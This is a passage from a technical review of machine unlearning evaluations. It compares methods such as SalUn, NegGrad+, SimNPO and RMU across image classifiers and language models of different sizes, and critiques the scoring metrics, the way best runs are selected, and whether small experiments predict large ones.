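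This makes some of the practical advice in the first version look too strong. On ViT-Small, NegGrad+ scores higher than fine-tuning in five of eight comparisons (two datasets, two proxies and two measures), although the team writes that ViT models consistently favour fine-tuning and suggests that global attention is the reason. The results for NegGrad+ are more consistent on CIFAR-100 with holdout retraining, where it has the highest ToW on ViT-Small, Swin-Tiny, DINOv2 and ResNet-50, whichever of the two published ResNet-50 scores is correct.

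### A substitute for ImageNet

To test larger models on more complex data, the team used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1K, which the networks had not seen in pretraining. The forget set has 3,000 of these images, chosen by holdout retraining. The other 47,000 serve as both retain and test data, so ToW has only two terms, one for the forget set and one for the rest.

| Network | Weights | Fine-tuning | NegGrad+ | SalUn |
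|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Small | 49 million | 0.780 ± 0.023 | 0.819 ± 0.018 | 0.743 ± 0.027 |
| Swin-Base | 88 million | 0.808 ± 0.007 | 0.837 ± 0.004 | 0.746 ± 0.013 |
| ViT-Base | 85 million | 0.843 ± 0.016 | 0.842 ± 0.005 | 0.773 ± 0.027 |

SalUn has the lowest mean on all three networks, and NegGrad+ matches or beats fine-tuning. The experiment is useful evidence that these methods can run on networks with almost 90 million weights and a task with 1,000 classes, but the scores are modest. The retrained Swin-Small classifies 69.4% of the forget set correctly, so an untouched model that classifies all of it correctly would score about 0.69, which is not much lower than SalUn's 0.743.

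The validation set has 50,000 images, the same number as CIFAR-100's training set. The team compares it instead with CIFAR-100's test set, which is one-fifth the size. With 50 images per class, the validation set has more variety than CIFAR-100 but fewer examples of each class.

Merging the retain and test data removes the check on generalisation. If unlearning lowered a model's accuracy on new photographs by 20 points but left it accurate on the 47,000 retained training images, the usual ToW would fall by a fifth, while the two-term version would not change. Dropping a term never lowers a score, so these results are not comparable with the three-term scores on CIFAR.

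Pretraining matters even more here than on CIFAR-10, because the networks had already learned the same 1,000 classes from about 1.28 million other images. The methods only have to remove what a network learned from 3,000 later examples of those classes. None of the pretraining images are in the forget set, so the experiment doesn't test whether a method could remove the influence of one of them, and it can't replace a test of unlearning on the full ImageNet training set.

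## Do small experiments predict larger ones?

If methods ranked the same on a few thousand images as on a million, researchers could compare all of them, including neural tangent kernel forgetting, with little compute. The ImageNet validation experiment in the 2026 transformer benchmark can't test this, because it changed the data, the networks and the score together. Two other image classification studies give more direct but conflicting evidence. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, found much the same ranking at every dataset size they tried. But Kim and colleagues found that methods that had done well on CIFAR-10 failed on ImageNet-1K.

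### Unlearning as a game

Tu and colleagues score forgetting with a game between a defender and an attacker. They randomly split a dataset into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the last two equal in size. The defender trains a model on the retain and forget sets and then unlearns the forget set. The attacker receives the unlearned model and some images, all from either the forget set or the test set, and has to guess which set they came from.

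For one division s of the data, the attacker's advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv}_s=\Pr[\text{answers "forget"}\mid\text{forget images}]-\Pr[\text{answers "forget"}\mid\text{test images}].$$

The Unlearning Quality score, Q, is 1 minus the absolute value of the best attacker's average advantage over all possible divisions. A retrained model scores exactly 1 because it trained on neither set, and each image is in the forget set as often as in the test set, so any bias towards particular images cancels out.

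Training a model for every division is impossible, so Tu and colleagues use two: a random division, and the same one with the forget and test sets swapped. They illustrate the idea with six images, A to F. Suppose that, against a retrained model, the attacker answers "forget" for A, E and F. If the forget set is A, B and C, the attacker is right about only A and D, or 33% of the time. Now suppose a flawed method leaves a trace that also gives B away. The attacker is then right 50% of the time, which an ordinary membership inference test would count as perfect unlearning. Swapping the sets exposes the flaw:

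| | Advantage, A–C forgotten | Advantage, D–F forgotten | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | −1/3 | +1/3 | 1 |
| Flawed method | 0 | +1/3 | 0.83 |

The score also has a mathematical link to certified removal. A method with an (ε, δ) guarantee must have

$$Q\ge\frac{4-4\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}-1.$$

With ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.0001, the bound guarantees a score of at least 0.70. Certified removal scored 0.997 on an MNIST task at those values. Once ε exceeds about 1.1, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

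In practice, Tu and colleagues use the strongest of several existing attacks, all of which classify one image at a time. These attacks miss so much that a model with no unlearning scored 0.587 in one test, so differences between methods occupy only part of the scale. Q also doesn't measure accuracy, so a useless model that gave every image the same output would score 1.

### Ten times more images

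The size tests used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, with a forget set of 10% of the training data. The scores below come from the preprint *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, an earlier version of a paper NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Each column shows the scores for a different share of the available data.

| Method | 10% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
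| SSD | 0.975 ± 0.008 | 0.939 ± 0.025 | 0.929 ± 0.021 | 0.928 ± 0.015 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.751 ± 0.024 | 0.679 ± 0.005 | 0.734 ± 0.006 | 0.791 ± 0.020 |
| SalUn | 0.476 ± 0.014 | 0.617 ± 0.016 | 0.689 ± 0.013 | 0.748 ± 0.004 |
| Retraining the last layer | 0.340 ± 0.017 | 0.586 ± 0.015 | 0.621 ± 0.014 | 0.634 ± 0.025 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.131 ± 0.011 | 0.585 ± 0.016 | 0.619 ± 0.014 | 0.634 ± 0.024 |
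| Gradient ascent | 0.124 ± 0.010 | 0.564 ± 0.018 | 0.603 ± 0.014 | 0.656 ± 0.035 |

The top three methods keep the same order at every size. Gradient ascent rises from last to fourth when all the data is used, but its lead over the two last-layer methods is smaller than the spread between runs. Tu and colleagues infer that people who maintain models may be able to choose a method by extrapolating from small experiments, without running a full-scale test.

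Small experiments may rank the methods in the same order as larger ones, but the gaps between methods change with the amount of data. With a tenth of the data, retraining the last layer beats fine-tuning it by 0.21, far more than the spread. With 40% of the data, the two methods tie. The gap between SalUn and Fisher forgetting shrinks from 0.28 to 0.04 over the whole range of dataset sizes, so a small experiment could lead someone to reject SalUn for a weakness that mostly disappears with more data.

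The experiment also covers a narrow range, from about 1,500 training images to 15,000. ImageNet-1K has 85 times as many images as the upper end. Half of the dataset went to training the attacks, and even the largest model, in the "100%" column, trained on only about 30% of CIFAR-10. In a related test, the reduced data gave an accuracy of 66%, compared with 85% for the full dataset.

The size test results don't include accuracy after unlearning. This matters most for Fisher forgetting, which came second in those tests but failed in every setting of *Deep Unlearn*. Noise in the weights can defeat an attack by making all the predictions worse, and Q would not reflect that loss of accuracy.

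Tu and colleagues also changed the network and the dataset:

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-44 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | MNIST, ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.968 | 0.923 | 0.998 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.847 | 0.832 | 0.895 | 0.606 | 0.990 |
| SalUn | 0.716 | 0.692 | 0.672 | 0.697 | 0.995 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.562 | 0.537 | 0.520 | 0.669 | 0.980 |
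| Retraining the last layer | 0.497 | 0.473 | 0.476 | 0.464 | 0.976 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.495 | 0.471 | 0.477 | 0.462 | 0.977 |

Network depth made almost no difference to how the methods ranked, but all these networks belong to one family, so the result is weak evidence about transformers. The dataset mattered more. Fisher forgetting dropped from second on CIFAR-10 to fourth on CIFAR-100, clearly behind gradient ascent, although the two datasets have the same number of images. On MNIST, every method scored above 0.97, so there was little difference to rank them by.

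The share of data to forget also affected the top of the ranking. SSD led when the forget set was 10% of the training data. At 40%, Fisher forgetting (0.908) and SalUn (0.895) averaged higher than SSD (0.837), although the spreads overlap. At 67%, SSD led again and SalUn had moved ahead of Fisher forgetting. Tu and colleagues describe the ranking as mostly consistent in all these tests, which is fair for SSD and the last-layer methods but overstates the consistency of the methods ranked between them.

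### What ImageNet-1K revealed

Kim and colleagues removed 100 random classes from a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on ImageNet-1K. They measured accuracy as usual, but also examined the network's representations, which are the lists of numbers that the layers before the final classifier compute for each image.

To compare two networks, they used centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X hold one network's representations of a set of images, one row per image, and Y the other's, each with its average row subtracted. In its linear form,

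$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^{\top},\,YY^{\top}\rangle}{\|XX^{\top}\|\,\|YY^{\top}\|}.$$

The matrix XXᵀ records how similar each pair of images is in the first network. CKA is close to 1 if both networks place a robin near a sparrow and far from a truck, even if the individual numbers differ.

The other test measures transfer to new tasks. It labels an image by a vote among the five images whose representations are most similar to its own. Kim and colleagues ran it on three other datasets: Office-Home (everyday objects), CUB (200 bird species) and DomainNet-126 (photographs, paintings and drawings). An unlearned network should do about as well on these datasets as the retrained one.

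They combine these measurements into two scores, both equal to 1 for the retrained model. The accuracy score works like ToW, with separate terms for test images of the forgotten and retained classes. The representation score multiplies average CKA by 1 minus the average gap in transfer accuracy. Values marked with an asterisk are calculated from the published measurements.

| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Accuracy score | Representation score |
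|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0% | 76.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Untouched | 79.2% | 80.1% | 0.05* | 0.81* |
| DUCK | 0.9% | 74.6% | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0% | 79.5% | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 2.1% | 73.9% | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| SCAR | 4.2% | 80.5% | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| SCRUB | 1.1% | 67.3% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.9% | 79.5% | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| SalUn | 10.4% | 19.7% | 0.15 | 0.06 |
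| Gradient ascent | 1.5% | 11.4% | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Random labels | 6.3% | 14.3% | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Pseudo-labelling trains the network to give each forgotten image the most likely label among the remaining classes. DUCK and SCAR move the forgotten image's representation towards the nearest wrong class. Contrastive unlearning separates the representations of forgotten and retained images.

Pseudo-labelling and DUCK have almost perfect accuracy scores, but their representation scores are barely above those of the original model. Pseudo-labelling hardly changed the representations. Its transfer accuracies were 80.3%, 43.3% and 84.0% on the three datasets, compared with 80.3%, 43.4% and 84.0% before unlearning and 77.3%, 36.9% and 82.0% after retraining. Kim and colleagues then reran the methods with every layer except the last one frozen. Accuracy and representations were both similar to those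 in the first runs, so they conclude that current methods mainly change the last layer, which can by itself stop a network from predicting a class.

Gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn instead damaged the representations. The resulting models had a CKA of about 0.1 or less with the retrained model and identified only 8% to 10% of the birds. A membership inference attack did not reveal the damage. It classified 98% of the forget set as unseen after gradient ascent, close to the 100% after retraining.

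Kim and colleagues ran SalUn on the forget set alone, but Fan and colleagues' published version also trains on the retain set. SalUn's collapse is therefore weak evidence about the published version.

### ConvNeXt and Swin

Kim and colleagues repeated the test on Swin-T and on ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network. They included only methods that don't depend on the architecture, so they left out DUCK and SCAR. The table gives the accuracy score.

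| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| SCRUB | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| SalUn | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Random labels | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

They report similar trends on all three networks, which is true of the two best methods and the three worst. But SCRUB and fine-tuning went from respectable scores to failure on the ConvNeXt. After SCRUB, the network classified just 0.1% of the retain set correctly, and after fine-tuning it still had 79.4% accuracy on the classes it was supposed to forget.

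The cause may be pretraining rather than architecture. Both newer networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset that includes most of the ImageNet-1K classes, while the ResNet-50 started from random weights. The newer networks' retrained references had therefore probably also learned from many of the forgotten classes, which makes these networks' representation scores hard to interpret.

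### Three explanations for a fall

A method that does well on CIFAR-10 may do badly on ImageNet-1K because it handles more data and more classes poorly, because the forgetting task is harder, or because the measurement is stricter. These explanations have different implications for whether small experiments predict larger ones, and neither study tests all three.

**More data and classes.** Tu and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the number of images, because their size test keeps the network, the forget share and the score the same. Their CIFAR-100 test suggests that the number of classes matters more, though the images changed as well. In Kim and colleagues' chart, random labels and SalUn score well on CIFAR-10 and poorly on ImageNet-1K, but this comparison can't isolate either effect because much else differs between the two experiments, including the amount of unlearning.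 A hundred ImageNet classes contain about 128,000 images and one CIFAR-10 class contains 5,000. With equal batch sizes, a single pass over the forget set therefore makes about 26 times as many updates on ImageNet, and a method that never trains on the retain set can't repair the damage they do.

The ImageNet study provides stronger evidence about changing the forgetting task. Kim and colleagues kept the same dataset and ResNet-50 but varied how many classes they removed and which ones. In one version, they removed the 100 classes whose representations were closest to the bird photographs in CUB. Each cell gives forget accuracy, then retain accuracy.

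| Method | 100 random classes | 300 random classes | 100 classes closest to CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0%, 76.0% | 0.0%, 78.9% | 0.0%, 74.9% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0%, 79.5% | 1.0%, 81.1% | 0.7%, 78.6% |
| DUCK | 0.9%, 74.6% | 0.9%, 79.5% | 6.8%, 74.7% |
| Contrastive unlearning | 2.1%, 73.9% | 0.7%, 81.1% | 0.5%, 43.4% |
| SCRUB | 1.1%, 67.3% | 55.6%, 80.9% | 0.0%, 3.5% |

SCRUB forgets too little when it has to remove 300 random classes and destroys the model when it has to remove 100 similar ones. Kim and colleagues suspect that its unbounded disagreement term is the cause. Tuning could also be the cause, since they chose the hyperparameters on random classes and reused them for similar ones. Either way, a method can collapse even when the original dataset stays the same size.

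Kim and colleagues score the same unlearned models by ordinary accuracy and by a stricter measurement, which isolates the effect of the stricter one. That effect explains why pseudo-labelling and DUCK were judged poorly despite losing almost no accuracy on ImageNet-1K. It can't explain the poor results of gradient ascent and random labels, which failed by ordinary accuracy.

The stricter measurement also has a weakness. Kim and colleagues compare the retrained model with itself, which gives it a perfect score, but a second model retrained from different random weights would not match it exactly. An unlearned model also shares its starting point with the original, so it may stay closer to the original for reasons unrelated to the forgotten data.

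Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, dealt with this by retraining ten models. They removed one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18 and measured CKA on the forgotten images. Pairs of retrained models gave a reference interval of 0.777 to 0.836. SSD reduced forget accuracy to 0% and kept retain accuracy at 97.4%, but its average CKA with the retrained models was 0.603, close to the untouched model's 0.580. The mismatch that Kim and colleagues found on ImageNet-1K also occurs on a small dataset, so scale isn't needed to explain it.

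A mismatch doesn't always mean that the forgotten data are recoverable. Yong and colleagues trained the unlearned models further on five images of the forgotten class. The SSD models regained 90% accuracy on that class after 25 to 35 epochs, while the retrained models that reached this level needed 44 to 48. But the amnesiac unlearning model, with a CKA of only 0.087, did not recover within the time allowed.

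### An experiment that could decide

Yong and colleagues also come close to a proper test of scale. They applied the same methods and measures to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. On all three, forget accuracy stayed near zero while CKA remained well below the retrained reference. However, they always removed one class, so the forget set shrank from 10% of the data on CIFAR-10 to 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on TinyImageNet. They also used only one retrained reference for each of the larger datasets, and treat those results as qualitative.

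A decisive experiment would keep the methods, the forget share, the metric and the tuning budget the same and vary only scale. ImageNet-1K could supply four versions of one dataset:

| | About 130 images per class | About 1,300 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| 100 classes | 13,000 images | 130,000 images |
| 1,000 classes | 130,000 images | 1.3 million images |

Two of the versions have the same total number of images but different numbers of classes. If the ranking changed between them, the number of images could not be the reason. Every model would be a ResNet-50 trained from random weights. A test of model size, the more common concern with language models, would instead keep the data fixed.

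The forget set should be a random 10% of the images, because Unlearning Quality doesn't work when a whole class is removed. In that case, all the forgotten images share a label that is rare among the test images, so an attacker could tell the two groups apart even with a retrained model. Accuracy gaps should be reported with the score, so that a ruined model can't rank first.

The largest version would take a lot of computation but would be feasible. Retraining the ResNet-50 took Kim and colleagues 4,667 minutes, or just over three days, on one graphics card, so training three original models for each of two swapped divisions would take about 19 days. Tuning could take longer. At the running times Kim and colleagues report for removing 100 classes, 100 trials would take about two days for pseudo-labelling and 63 days for DUCK. The experimenters would therefore have to decide whether an equal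 budget means the same number of trials or the same amount of computation.

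## Language models: different base models and sizes

Language models come in families whose members differ mainly in size, so researchers can study the effect of size more directly than they have with image models. They can't avoid pretraining, however. Every unlearning method in this section, and the reference it should match, starts from a model already trained on a vast amount of text.

### A reference that shares the pretraining

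Retraining a language model from scratch to remove a few documents would cost far too much. Lizzo and Heck (2026) write in *Unlearning in LLMs* that even partial retraining is prohibitively expensive for models with billions of weights. They also consider sharded training (SISA) rarely practical at this scale, partly because it needs much more storage.

Most experiments therefore use a smaller problem. Researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on new documents, then try to remove some of those documents (the forget set). The retrained reference is the same pretrained model fine-tuned without the forget set, which takes little enough compute to be practical.

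As with pretrained vision models, the reference keeps whatever the network learned in pretraining, so the comparison can show only whether a method reversed the fine-tuning. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on a set of biographies, and a violinist asks the company to delete hers. If the pretraining text included an encyclopedia article about her, the reference can still give her birthplace, and an unlearned model that also gives it matches the reference on that question. A method that removed the fact entirely would differ more from the reference and would seem to have forgotten too much.

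### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Three benchmarks dominate this work, and they deal with pretraining differently. The letter B in a model's name stands for billions of weights.

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Models in the studies below | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | some of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers each | Llama-2 7B; Llama 3 at 1B, 3B and 8B; Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 7B | yes |
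| MUSE News | BBC articles | Llama-2 7B | yes |
| MUSE Books | text from the Harry Potter series | ICLM-7B | yes |
| WMDP | hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Zephyr-7B | no |

The authors in TOFU are fictional, so no model can have learned about them in pretraining. The usual forget set, forget10, covers 20 authors and 400 questions. Knowledge of Harry Potter, which MUSE Books uses as its forget set, is harder to isolate. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) reports a knowledge score of 47.1 for the original MUSE Books model on questions about the forget set, and 30.3 for the retrained reference. Some of that 30.3 may come from lucky guesses and some from reviews and fan sites in the pretraining text, but we can't tell from the score how much comes from each.

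WMDP's 3,668 multiple-choice questions test what an off-the-shelf model learned in pretraining, so there is no fine-tuning stage to reverse. A true reference would require pretraining again without the hazardous text. Researchers instead look for accuracy near chance on these questions and little change on general ones. Di Gennaro and colleagues describe WMDP as if it began with fine-tuning like the other two, which doesn't fit how the benchmark works.

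Changing the benchmark therefore also changes the model, the kind of text, the measurements and sometimes the target. In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same seven methods on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, but they used none of their six TOFU models on the other two benchmarks. If a method does well on TOFU and badly on WMDP, we can't tell from these results whether the model or the task is the reason.

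### OpenUnlearning: eight methods on one small model

Many of the methods are variations on GradDiff, which works much like NegGrad+.

NPO (negative preference optimization) also makes the forgotten answers less likely, but it multiplies the gradient-ascent update by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability. With β = 0.1, the update is a third smaller than gradient ascent's once the answer is a thousand times less likely, and about four-fifths smaller once it is ten billion times less likely.

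SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and averages over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer, so the update doesn't depend on the answer's length. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which came out with WMDP, trains three layers to move the network's internal representations of forget-set text towards a random vector, while keeping those of retained text where they were.

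Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, explain why such methods were hard to compare. RMU had been introduced only for WMDP, NPO had different formulas in the TOFU and MUSE code, and the method UNDIAL had no implementation for any of the three benchmarks. MUSE had a membership inference attack that TOFU lacked. Their framework puts nine methods, 16 measures and all three benchmarks in one code base, so researchers can apply one benchmark's measures to another. It supplies TOFU models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. The published ranking uses only the smallest, a Llama 3.2 model that fits in 20 GB of graphics memory and takes about 15 minutes per experiment.

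Dorna and colleagues allow each of the eight ranked methods 27 tuning trials, although the grids they list have only 20 combinations for GradDiff and 24 for SimNPO. They choose each method's best run based only on forgetting and utility, not privacy, so their search doesn't need a retrained model, unlike the one in *Deep Unlearn*.

The final ranking includes privacy again. The forgetting score is high if the model no longer reproduces the answers, and the privacy score is high if membership inference attacks give similar results for the unlearned and retrained models. Utility is measured relative to the original model. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, which is low if any one of them is low. IdkNLL and IdkDPO train the model to answer "I don't know", AltPO trains it to give plausible false answers, and UNDIAL trains it to match a version of its own predictions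 in which the forgotten token is less likely.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47* |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
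| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

(The value with an asterisk follows from the formula. The published table repeats 0.58 there.)

SimNPO ranks first, but only 0.01 ahead of RMU, and the table doesn't report the spread between runs. Leaving out privacy moves GradDiff from last place to first and puts six methods above the retrained model, because the forgetting score keeps rising as a model forgets more than retraining would remove.

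Dorna and colleagues' selection rule favours runs that suppress the answers most, but the final score then penalises those runs for no longer resembling the retrained model. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, ranked the same eight methods on the same 1B model and forget set, but included privacy when they chose each method's best run. Their privacy scores were 0.875 for NPO and 0.952 for AltPO, compared with 0.06 for both in Dorna and colleagues' study. AltPO came first, NPO second and SimNPO third, while RMU dropped to sixth and UNDIAL to seventh. The two studies also searched different hyperparameter values, so the selection rule may not explain the whole change. Still, anyone who quotes SimNPO's first place should also state how Dorna and colleagues selected the runs.

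### What changes with model size

Di Gennaro and colleagues studied the effect of size using four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on all the TOFU authors and compared its answers with the correct ones using ROUGE, a word-overlap score from 0 to 1. They did this once with the original questions (exact recall) and once with paraphrased questions. Then they unlearned the forget set with SimNPO and with MASC, a method they introduce. MASC makes each forgotten token less likely until other tokens can compete with it, and stops training once this holds for enough tokens.

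For each measure they fitted a power law,

$$s(N)=C\,N^{\alpha},$$

where N is the number of weights. A model ten times as large then has a score 10^α times as high.

| Measure | Exponent α | Factor for a tenfold larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall before unlearning | 0.269 | 1.86 |
| Paraphrased recall before unlearning | 0.111 | 1.29 |
| Exact recall after SimNPO | −0.004 | 0.99 |
| Paraphrased recall after SimNPO | 0.019 | 1.04 |
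| Retained utility after SimNPO | 0.149 | 1.41 |
| Exact recall after MASC | 0.018 | 1.04 |
| Paraphrased recall after MASC | −0.041 | 0.91 |
| Retained utility after MASC | 0.157 | 1.44 |

Before unlearning, larger models were much better at repeating an answer to the original question and somewhat better at answering a paraphrase of it. After unlearning, models of every size recalled the forget set about equally well, but larger models had higher utility on the retained data. Di Gennaro and colleagues conclude that larger models improve the trade-off mainly by raising utility.

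The factor of 1.86 can't apply far beyond the tested sizes, because exact recall was already close to its maximum of 1 at 7 billion weights. The growth may not all be memorisation either. Before fine-tuning, when no model had seen the invented authors, the same score already rose from 0.198 for the smallest model to 0.425 for the largest. An answer can also share many words with the correct one and still get the fact wrong. When Dorna and colleagues compared 30 models trained on the forget set's facts with 30 trained without them, the word-overlap score ROUGE was higher for the model trained on the facts in only about 79% of pairs.

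These starting scores also make the results after unlearning harder to interpret. The fitted curves put exact recall at about 0.38 or 0.39 for the smallest model, almost twice its score before fine-tuning. For the largest model, they put it at about 0.38 with SimNPO and 0.41 with MASC, slightly below its own score before fine-tuning. Similar recall could therefore mean that the small model still holds much of the forget set and the large one very little. However, fine-tuning on the retained authors also teaches a model the style of the answers, which could explain part of the small model's rise in recall. A retrained reference at each size would show whether the gap to retraining really stays constant. The rise in utility may also partly reflect how capable the larger models were before unlearning.

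The study compares only two methods, so it is weak evidence on whether a full ranking holds when model size changes. Yang and colleagues provide more useful evidence. They tuned seven methods on TOFU, with seven runs per method on each of six models, and gave each method a score that combines erasure and retention. WGA, SatImp and BS-T give different weights to parts of the training loss, and LUNAR redirects the model's internal representations. The table gives each method's rank.

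| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BS-T | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LUNAR | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| WGA | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| SatImp | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| SimNPO | 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| NPO | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| GradDiff | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

BS-T ranks first on every model, and NPO and GradDiff never rank higher than fifth. The middle ranks vary more, with SimNPO anywhere from third to sixth, but some of the differences in score are tiny, such as 7.115 for SimNPO and 7.114 for WGA on Llama 8B. Neither family shows a steady trend with size, so a test on a 1B model would have identified the best method here but not the order of the rest.

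The choice of score affects the ranking of methods at least as much as model size does. Yang and colleagues also had a language model judge the quality of the answers. On Llama 3B, WGA has the second-highest combined score but ranks sixth on answer quality, with 0.37 compared with 6.25 for the original model and 7.37 for LUNAR.

### A depth score at three sizes

As with image classifiers, a language model may stop giving an answer while its inner layers still carry the information. Lee and colleagues test for this using two models with the same architecture. They run the unlearned model on a forgotten question, copy its internal state at one layer into the original model, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer falls. If the information is still present, the original model can use it and the probability hardly falls. They then divide this drop by the drop caused by copying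 in the retrained model's state instead. Averaging over layers and questions gives the Unlearning Depth Score, where 0 means the information is intact and 1 means it is erased as thoroughly as by retraining.

To check the score at different sizes, they applied it to Llama models that had never seen some or all of the forget set.

| Share of the forget set never seen | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
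| 0% | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last row equals 1 because those models are the references. The other rows are in the right order at every size, which is good evidence that the score works on larger models. The values drop slightly as size increases, so a small difference between a 1B and an 8B model doesn't necessarily mean that unlearning was deeper in one of them.

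The check involves no unlearning methods, and all 150 unlearned models in the study have 1 billion weights, so the study doesn't show whether NPO or RMU erases as deeply at 8 billion. The score also depends on the shared pretraining. If both the original and the retrained model learned a fact in pretraining, copying the retrained model's state causes almost no fall, and the score excludes questions about that fact.

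### Why RMU barely forgets in one TOFU test

Di Gennaro and colleagues used RMU as a baseline on TOFU and MUSE. The table gives RMU's results on the forget set as percentages. The TOFU row measures overlap with the correct answers, and the MUSE rows measure how closely the model reproduces the text.

| Setting | Before unlearning | After RMU | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Llama-2 7B | 97.6 | 92.0 | 39.9 |
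| MUSE News, Llama-2 7B | 57.3 | 27.2 | 20.3 |
| MUSE Books, ICLM-7B | 99.7 | 11.1 | 14.5 |

On TOFU, RMU left the model almost unchanged. The forgotten answers still had an average probability of about 90%, compared with 15% after retraining, and utility fell only from 0.628 to 0.618. GradDiff reduced the overlap on the same model to 40.2%, almost exactly the retrained model's level. From this table alone, a reader might conclude that RMU, which was designed to remove hazardous knowledge, can't remove facts about individual authors.

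The results from OpenUnlearning rule out that explanation. With tuning, RMU scored higher on forgetting TOFU than the retrained model did (0.47 against 0.31), although the model lost over a third of its utility. So TOFU's questions don't in themselves prevent RMU from working. The base model doesn't either, because RMU removed much of the news text from a Llama-2 7B.

The remaining explanations for RMU's failure are its hyperparameters, which seem the likelier cause, and some combination of this model and this dataset. Dorna and colleagues ran 27 trials in OpenUnlearning, covering three layers, three learning rates and three lengths for the random target vector. Di Gennaro and colleagues took settings from the original papers and code wherever they could, but RMU's original paper was written for WMDP, and they don't list the RMU values they used on TOFU. A target vector that is long compared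 with one model's representations may be short compared with another's, and the best layer may differ too. The model's utility also barely changed, which suggests that the intervention was too weak. Running the 27 OpenUnlearning trials on Llama-2 7B, with the layer numbers adapted to the deeper network, would test whether the hyperparameters were the cause. If RMU still didn't make the model forget, the combination of model and data would become the better explanation.

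### Carrying hyperparameters to another benchmark

Inherited hyperparameters caused similar trouble in the vision benchmarks. Yang and colleagues give an example of the tuning needed to avoid it for language models, in which finding a good setting takes up to seven runs and a new model or dataset requires another six. For WMDP and MUSE, they started from each method's best TOFU settings and made five further runs. They report that this usually found good values faster than starting afresh. The main results are for the models after these extra runs, so they don't show how well the TOFU settings would have worked unchanged.

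UnlearningSoup is meant to replace some of this tuning by averaging the weights of several models. One version, EfficientSoup, trains two unlearned models with default hyperparameters and different random seeds, then searches for the best mixture of these two and the original model. The search only requires evaluating each mixture. EfficientSoup saved about 70% of the computing time on TOFU, mostly because it needs two training runs instead of seven, and about 60% on WMDP and MUSE.

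The mixtures usually scored higher than the best tuned model, and the weakest methods often gained the most. On Llama 1B, the difference between the best and worst of the seven methods shrank from 2.1 points to 1.1. SimNPO fell from third place to sixth, below GradDiff, although its score had improved. Seven tuning runs were evidently too few to get the best result from every method, and part of the earlier ranking reflected how well each method did with so few runs.

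The gains on MUSE Books are harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues count less memorisation as better without comparing it with a retrained model. EfficientSoup lowered SimNPO's memorisation score from 15.6 to 10.9, which they present as a 30% improvement. By the same formula, the retrained model in Di Gennaro and colleagues' experiments would score about 24. SimNPO alone had therefore probably already reduced memorisation below the level of a retrained model, and EfficientSoup moved it further from that level.

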